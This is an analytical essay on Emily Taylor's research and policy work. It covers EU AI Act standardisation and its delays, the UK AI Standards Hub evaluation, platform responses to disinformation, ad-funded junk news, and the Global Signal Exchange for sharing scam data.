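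The draft contained two safeguards against bad standards. A national authority could order changes to a system that threatened safety or rights, even if the system complied with the law, and the authors welcomed this power. The Commission could also write its own "common specifications" where standards were missing or inadequate, if a committee of member states approved. The authors were torn about this second power, which could fill gaps and override standards that neglected human rights, but would also let the Commission bypass the standards bodies' expertise and consultation. The EU had already tried common specifications for medical devices, and manufacturers complained that some went further than the legislation behind them.

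### The law as adopted, and its missing standards

The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024. It kept harmonised standards at its centre, along with both safeguards. It also dealt with a problem that the authors had said no standard could solve. Microsoft and Google had complained that the draft put too much responsibility on companies that make AI systems and too little on those that choose to use them in risky settings. The adopted law also places duties on these "deployers", such as an employer that uses the CV-sorting program.

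The authors' warning about how long standards take has proved the most accurate. They quoted ISO's estimate of about three years from first proposal to publication, and noted that the main bodies had published only nine AI standards in 2019 and 2020. The European Commission nonetheless allowed less than two years for the high-risk standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, it requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025.

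The EU instead changed the law with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the rules for recruitment software and other listed uses were due to apply. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU cited the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

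CEN and CENELEC published the first of the requested standards in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises and checks its own work. The others are still in development, so the company with the CV-sorting program has no European standard on how to deal with the gap between men and women.

It is also too early to say whether the standards will protect rights badly, since almost none of them exist. The concern about who writes them remains. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Almost five years earlier, McFadden and colleagues had recommended early public roadmaps and training for people from outside the standards world.

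### Evaluating the UK's AI Standards Hub

The same paper suggested national "AI standards hubs" to bring such people in. Britain launched one in October 2022. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, led it with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. The Hub offered training, events, online forums and a searchable database of standards. It aimed to help people in British AI understand and influence standards, and to give the UK a stronger voice on standards abroad.

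The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put about £1.3 million into the Hub and commissioned Oxford Information Labs to evaluate its six-month pilot. In *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023*, Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco (2023) judged the pilot "widely successful". By the end of the pilot the database covered 346 standards and 869 people had opened accounts. The Hub had held 13 events with 801 live attendees in total. Interviewees described the standards world as "impenetrable" to newcomers and praised the Hub for guiding them through it. Its training was especially popular with people from private companies.

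The evidence behind that verdict is thin. The evaluators relied on a survey of users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the department and the three partners, and the partners' own monitoring reports. The department conducted the survey and the interviews. Only 29 people, about 3 percent of account holders, answered the survey. The evaluators warned that the percentages should be treated with caution and that unenthusiastic users were less likely to reply.

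Some of the percentages look much less convincing as head counts. The evaluation reports that 82.4 percent of respondents considered the Hub a good place to collaborate and share knowledge. No more than 29 people answered, so that figure must mean 14 out of 17. On how well the Hub was helping the British AI community influence standards, 68 percent of respondents, or 17 out of 25, were "promoters". That label is generous, because respondents gave a score from 1 to 10 and the evaluators counted anyone who gave 6 or more as a promoter. The customer surveys that made the term familiar count only those who give a 9 or a 10.

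The evaluation's design also made a finding of failure unlikely. Because the pilot was so short, the evaluators counted any step towards the Hub's long-term goals as positive. That was fair to a new project, but it means that the verdict "widely successful" is weak evidence that the Hub was worth the money. Taylor and colleagues also relied mostly on the partners' own accounts of how they had worked together.

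Nobody measured whether the Hub changed a standard. The evaluation counts 793 clicks from the Hub's database to the British Standards Institution's site, where people could read draft standards, but not how many people commented or joined a committee. Most interviewees said they could not judge whether the Hub had affected the adoption of standards. The department and the partners believed it was already having an international impact, while users were less aware of anything concrete it had done abroad.

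The evaluators made five sensible but mostly managerial recommendations. They advised the Hub to plan its long-term funding, keep building its community, set priorities, refine its international work and collect more useful data, which would have helped most.

### China and the limits of rivalry

Huawei also appears in *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence*, but as less of a threat than in the article on New IP. In 2018 Huawei and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre were among the founders of ETSI's group on securing AI. McFadden and colleagues cited Huawei's membership mainly to show that a "European" standards body was already international, so the EU could not sensibly choose between bodies by geography.

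The authors did see a strategic side to standards. China's Standards 2035 plan linked domestic standards to the trade advantages of having other countries adopt them, and the authors wanted democracies to cooperate so that new standards would reflect democratic values. Responses to the Commission's consultation were divided. ANEC worried about adopting cybersecurity standards that non-European companies had helped write, while another respondent wanted Europe to work with the "standardisation superpower China" to avoid damaging world trade.

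Nora von Ingersleben-Seip's research on AI standard-setting gives some support to the second view. She found that technical experts from rival states, including the United States and China, readily cooperate on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. This counts against assuming that every Chinese delegate is there to compete with other states. It gives less reason for confidence in the EU's plan, because a harmonised standard for recruitment software has to be both technical and ethical. Experts from both countries could agree on how to measure bias and still disagree about how much of it to allow.

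Taylor's own views on the wider competition are harder to establish, because it is difficult to find anything under her name alone on US–China rivalry in AI, the US ban on the Chinese-owned app TikTok, internet governance as a model for AI, or risks from advanced AI. She may well have discussed some of these subjects in her former weekly column for World Politics Review. The nearest statement on record is her 2021 evidence to MPs about American sanctions on Huawei, which concerned 5G. In March 2024 Oxford Information Labs posted a conversation between her and the broadcaster Mariella Frostrup about the EU's AI Act and technical standards. That November it published an account of the ITU's 2024 standards assembly, linking the assembly to a UN review of internet governance.

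### Is the internet a good model for AI?

The main lesson Taylor and her co-authors took from the internet was about standards. McFadden and colleagues pointed to the internet's simple, open core protocols, which let completely different networks exchange data. They hoped good AI standards could also open markets and encourage innovation.

The comparison between internet and AI standards has limits. Engineers can test whether an internet standard works, for example by checking that an email arrives, but no similar test shows that a recruitment program is fair. The internet's early networks also had a strong reason to agree on standards, since each became more useful by connecting to the others. A company with a leading AI model doesn't need its rivals' models in that way.

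Power is also more concentrated in AI than it was in the early internet. Universities, public agencies and many small networks built the early internet, and open bodies like the IETF suited them. A few companies build the most capable AI models, and a few governments can restrict the chips those companies need. A multistakeholder forum could write good rules for them but have no way to enforce them, whereas ICANN can revoke a registrar's accreditation. The closest equivalent in AI is probably the EU's power to keep a product off its market, which belongs to governments rather than to a multistakeholder forum.

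Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi examined the limits of standards for advanced AI in 2025, and Europe's experience suggests that those limits are real. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The final law has such rules and allows harmonised standards for these models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. If ISO's estimate of three years holds, a standard requested then would arrive in late 2029, long after the models it was written for had become out of date.

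The Commission relies on a code of practice for these models instead. Independent experts drafted it with comments from AI companies, academics and civil society groups, so in some ways it is closer to the multistakeholder tradition than the work of CEN and CENELEC. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard. But according to the European Parliament timeline, following the code does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

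## From online disinformation to shared data on scams, 2018–2026

Taylor had studied voluntary promises by technology companies well before the EU's code of practice for AI models. After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook, Google and Twitter came under pressure over disinformation and responded with many new measures. Taylor and her colleagues at Oxford Information Labs worked with researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute to assess these measures and, later, to study how disinformation sites made money. Since 2024 she has mostly worked on online fraud, which uses much of the same infrastructure.

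### What the platforms promised

In *Industry Responses to the Malicious Use of Social Media* (2018), Taylor, Walsh and Bradshaw reviewed 125 announcements from November 2016 to September 2018, 80 by Facebook, 26 by Google and 19 by Twitter. They sorted the promises into ten types and checked whether the companies had changed their terms of service to match. The most common promise, in 64 announcements, was to enforce existing rules. Changes to algorithms appeared in 53.

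The platforms' rules hardly changed. The authors concluded that the platforms had always had the power to act but had failed to use it. They also noticed that the companies had promised to make disinformation less visible without amending their terms to explain what they would demote, how they would tell users, or how users could appeal. Taylor and Hoffmann (2019), in *Industry Responses to Computational Propaganda and Social Media Manipulation*, reached similar conclusions from 73 announcements and news articles and 37 policies. The paper added LinkedIn and Reddit and counted YouTube separately, but its coverage ended in April 2018.

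In *The Market of Disinformation*, Hoffmann, Taylor and Bradshaw (2019) examined whether the platforms' changes to their algorithms had reduced the spread of disinformation, which a count of announcements could not show. They read marketing industry reports and interviewed nine experts, four of them in digital marketing, because the platforms kept their algorithms secret. They reasoned that people who spread disinformation use the same techniques as marketers, so if marketers had not needed to change their methods, the platforms had probably not done much to stop disinformation.

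In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful interactions", such as comments and private shares. The marketers said they had adapted without fundamentally changing what they did. One method was to show a post first to people it would annoy, then aim it at the intended audience once their comments had raised its score. Average engagement fell from eight shares per post to four or fewer after Facebook's change, but was recovering by the end of the year.

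This is indirect evidence from a handful of people, and the most direct evidence in the report is less gloomy. Bradshaw's own audit of Google Search found that low-quality news sites lost a lot of visibility after Google's changes, although they began to recover in 2019. The report's case for legislation has held up better. It called for "digital imprints", labels that identify who is behind online campaign material. Parliament required them in the Elections Act 2022. Voluntary measures are easier to reverse. In January 2025, for example, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States.

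### How advertising pays for junk news

In *Follow the Money* (2020), Taylor, Neudert and colleagues studied 830 websites that had published news about Covid-19. They classed 555 as professional news and 275 as "junk news and disinformation". They counted a site as junk if it failed at least three of five tests (professionalism, style, credibility, bias and imitation of real news outlets) or if fact-checkers had flagged it for false content.

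The authors first looked at how easily people could find these sites. A commercial tool scored each site from 1 to 100 on how well it was likely to rank in search engines. The top 100 professional sites averaged 79 and the top 100 junk sites 66, a score marketers still consider excellent. Links from other sites help raise the score, even when the person linking disapproves of the site. Researchers at Georgetown University had linked 45 times to the anti-Islam site FrontPage Magazine in their work on Islamophobia, which probably improved its ranking slightly. They could have avoided this with a "no follow" tag, which tells search engines to ignore a link.

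Online advertising makes visitors worth money. Suppose a site that runs ads through a platform such as Google's publishes a false story about a Covid-19 cure. An airline is using the same platform to reach people who are planning a holiday, whatever they are reading. When one of those people searches for the cure and opens the story, the platform shows her the airline's ad. If she clicks on it, the airline pays the platform, which passes part of the money to the site. With some ads, the site earns nothing unless she also buys something. Because the airline chose an audience rather than particular sites, it may not know where its money went, as Vice reported.

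To identify the ad platforms, the team visited the home pages of the top 100 sites in each group in April and May 2020 and recorded what an ad blocker detected. Google supplied ads to 61 of the junk sites and 59 of the professional ones, while Amazon supplied ads to 15 and 22, respectively. The junk-site counts cover only the most prominent of the 275 sites, and the ads indicate a possible source of income but not how much each site earned. An older estimate from the Global Disinformation Index, which Vice cited, put the income of 20,000 disinformation sites at $235 million a year, or about $12,000 each.

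*BLACKLIST* (2020), from the partisan conservative site NewsBusters, accused the researchers of smearing conservative outlets. The list included many such outlets, but also left-leaning sites such as Alternet and Truthout. A better objection is that the label applied to a whole site. The study can't be used to work out how much money came from false stories about Covid-19, and an advertiser who avoids the site also stops paying for its accurate articles.

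Officials were still gathering evidence on how legitimate ads inadvertently fund legal but harmful content, according to the February minutes of Britain's Online Advertising Taskforce (2026), which brings together government, regulators and industry.

### The Global Signal Exchange

Some of these arguments don't arise with fraud, because platforms were reluctant to rule on what was true in politics but nobody defends a fake bank website. In October 2024 Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) and the DNS Research Federation, which Taylor co-founded, announced the Global Signal Exchange. The exchange formally launched in January 2025 as a UK non-profit owned by Oxford Information Labs.

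A "signal" is data linked to suspected fraud, such as a domain name, a full web address, an IP address or an email address. The Global Signal Exchange (2025) describes itself as a "meta aggregator", which combines other organisations' data. Contributors include Google, Amazon and Britain's National Crime Agency, and Singapore became the first government to join in September 2025. Some signals start with volunteers who keep scammers talking to waste their time. Members of the public send these volunteers screenshots of live scams, and AI extracts web addresses, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallets from them, according to SecurityBrief UK.

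Suppose a bank that is an accredited member of the exchange finds a copy of its login page at a new domain. The bank uploads the domain as a signal and chooses who may see it. An advertising company on the exchange retrieves the signal, checks its records and finds an account running ads for the page. It can suspend the account, and a phone company can block text messages that contain the link. Without the exchange, the bank would have to contact each company separately. Members can also report whether a signal was genuine. In June 2026 the exchange added a way to do this automatically and in bulk, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported.

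The exchange has grown quickly. The DNS Research Federation brought about 40 million signals to it in October 2024. By 15 May 2025 there were 212 million, according to Google's *Leveraging AI through the Global Signal Exchange to tackle scams* (2025), including just over 7 million from Google. PPC Land gives totals of 380 million for September 2025 and 1.2 billion for June 2026. A podcast's figure of 70 million is probably a running total from early 2025. These figures can't be used to count scams, because one scam can use many domains and one malicious address can appear in several ad campaigns.

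The exchange's best-known success began with 87 email addresses and four web addresses from the National Crime Agency. Mobile Europe's *UK's Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers' backing* describes how Google used them to find a group of Gmail accounts run by a criminal network in West Africa. The work led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and the discovery of more than 5,000 fake websites. Taylor said the case showed that the exchange was "no longer a concept". It does show how much a good lead can uncover, but Google found the network by analysing accounts on its own service, and the agency could have sent Google the same list directly. The exchange should be most useful when several companies act on the same signal, and Google is the only company named as acting on this one.

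Google and Amazon, which compete for advertising, have also used the exchange to share data on malicious ads. In its March progress report, the Online Advertising Taskforce (2026) said the two companies had begun exchanging web addresses and types of attack, including "cloaking", in which a scammer shows reviewers a harmless page and victims a different one. The pilot was meant to build confidence and to show how much the companies' data overlapped. A minister praised it for removing barriers to sharing, but the volume was modest and the taskforce had not yet added performance measures. The pilot has shown that the companies are willing to share this information, but so far it has not shown that people see fewer malicious ads.

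### Whom scammers target

OXIL Research, the non-profit arm of Oxford Information Labs, used the exchange's data to study how scammers choose their victims. Its *Rethinking Scam Prevention* (2026) covers 28.6 million domain-based signals collected in 2025, a small part of the exchange's total. AI scored how closely each signal's meaning matched different groups of people, ages and lures. A domain that promised quick debt relief, for example, should score highly for people with money problems. The published summary gives no error rate for these scores or explanation of how people checked them.

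The general population accounted for 34 percent of the total weighted score, which suggests that many scammers try to reach as many people as possible. Signals aimed at people in a difficult situation made up 38.7 percent across all groups, and most of these appealed to financial distress or aspiration. Gambling made up 48.1 percent of the most explicit signals. Groups with protected characteristics, such as people with mental health conditions, accounted for only 2.73 percent, but the scams aimed at them were more carefully tailored and sometimes targeted their families too.

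Older adults ranked eleventh among the targeted groups, while 58.4 percent of signals targeted people aged 18 to 60. These figures help correct the stereotype of the elderly victim, but they show whom scammers target rather than who loses money. They may also miss older people who are scammed by telephone, since those scams may not involve a website. OXIL Research acknowledged that scammers presumably reach people both online and offline.

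The accompanying news release, OXIL Research's *Large scale, AI Analysis of Scam Signals calls for Safeguarding approach* (2026), goes too far when it says that temporary situations, not fixed characteristics such as old age or disability, determine risk. Domain names cannot establish that, and OXIL Research's own consumer survey suggests otherwise. In preliminary results reported by PPC Land, people with cognitive or memory disabilities were more than twice as likely as the national average to lose money to scams.

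The policy proposal is more persuasive. Most campaigns teach individuals to spot a scam. OXIL Research wants to borrow "safeguarding" from health, education and social care, where organisations share information and step in when they see signs of danger. A bank might train its staff to notice a customer who is taking instructions by phone while making an unusual transfer. "Consumers are not the weakest link when it comes to online crime," Taylor said, though she wants safeguarding to add to public education, not replace it. The proposal doesn't depend on the ranking of victims, since anybody can be tired or frightened when a scam reaches them. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy, because companies would have to watch their customers' lives more closely to notice that someone is bereaved or in debt. Taylor had objected to that kind of intrusion in "The Privatization of Human Rights".

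AI makes it harder to rely on individuals to spot a scam. Taylor discussed cloned voices and impersonation fraud on BBC Radio 4, according to OXIL's *Emily spoke with Anita Anand on BBC Radio 4 about AI clones*, a short notice that does not quote her. Jorij Abraham, GASA's managing director, said in Amazon's 2025 interview *Building a United Front Against Scams* that some experts expected that within two years they would be unable to tell fake voices from real ones. The exchange can help only if a scam leaves data to share. A call in a cloned voice may involve no website, so phone numbers and payment details become more important than domains.

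### Does sharing signals reduce fraud?

According to Interisle Consulting Group's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026), sent to ICANN's board, security providers had already blocklisted 10 percent of the generic domains registered in 2025. Including projected future cases, the share could reach 20 percent, or 16.8 million domains. Scammers can replace a blocked site cheaply, so losses may not fall even when many sites are blocked. Better evidence that the exchange works would be a shorter time between the first report and the last block, or fewer victims at companies that joined than at similar companies that did not. The exchange's supporters have published neither. Taylor points instead to disabled accounts and criminal referrals, which are real results but do not show how much money people kept.

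The companies best placed to remove a malicious domain have also been slow to join. In the interview *Confronting Scams at Scale* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), Emily Taylor and her co-founder Lucien Taylor named registrars, hosting companies and telecoms firms as laggards. Banks see the value of sharing data but worry about the law. The founders reply that members can start by sharing less sensitive data, such as web addresses, with a small group.

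Sharing data spreads mistakes as easily as good information. If a hacker uses a small shop's website to host a fake login page, the domain may stay on blocklists after the owner has cleaned it up. The shop could lose its ads, email and search traffic at the same time because of a wrong report. PPC Land asked who would be liable. Accreditation should keep out malicious reports, and the feedback tools should help members identify unreliable sources. But the shop is not a member, and it needs to know who reported it and how to appeal. Taylor and her co-authors had found this information missing from the platforms' terms in 2018.

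Google's role is also awkward because it is a founding partner of the exchange and sells the ads that some scammers buy. In 2024 it blocked or removed 415 million ads under the policies most closely associated with scams. The exchange runs on Google Cloud and uses Google's AI, and Google's charitable arm supported the study of scam victims. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* (2026) calls the exchange "Google's Global Signal Exchange". At the launch, Taylor described the partners' contributions as equal, while Abraham credited Google with "data, funding and AI capabilities", according to GASA.

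None of this shows that Google has influenced the results, and an exchange without the largest advertising company would be much less useful. But the exchange also ranks domains, hosting companies and other infrastructure providers by how much they contribute to fraud. If it ranked Google's advertising and hosting services the same way and published the results, outsiders could judge its independence.
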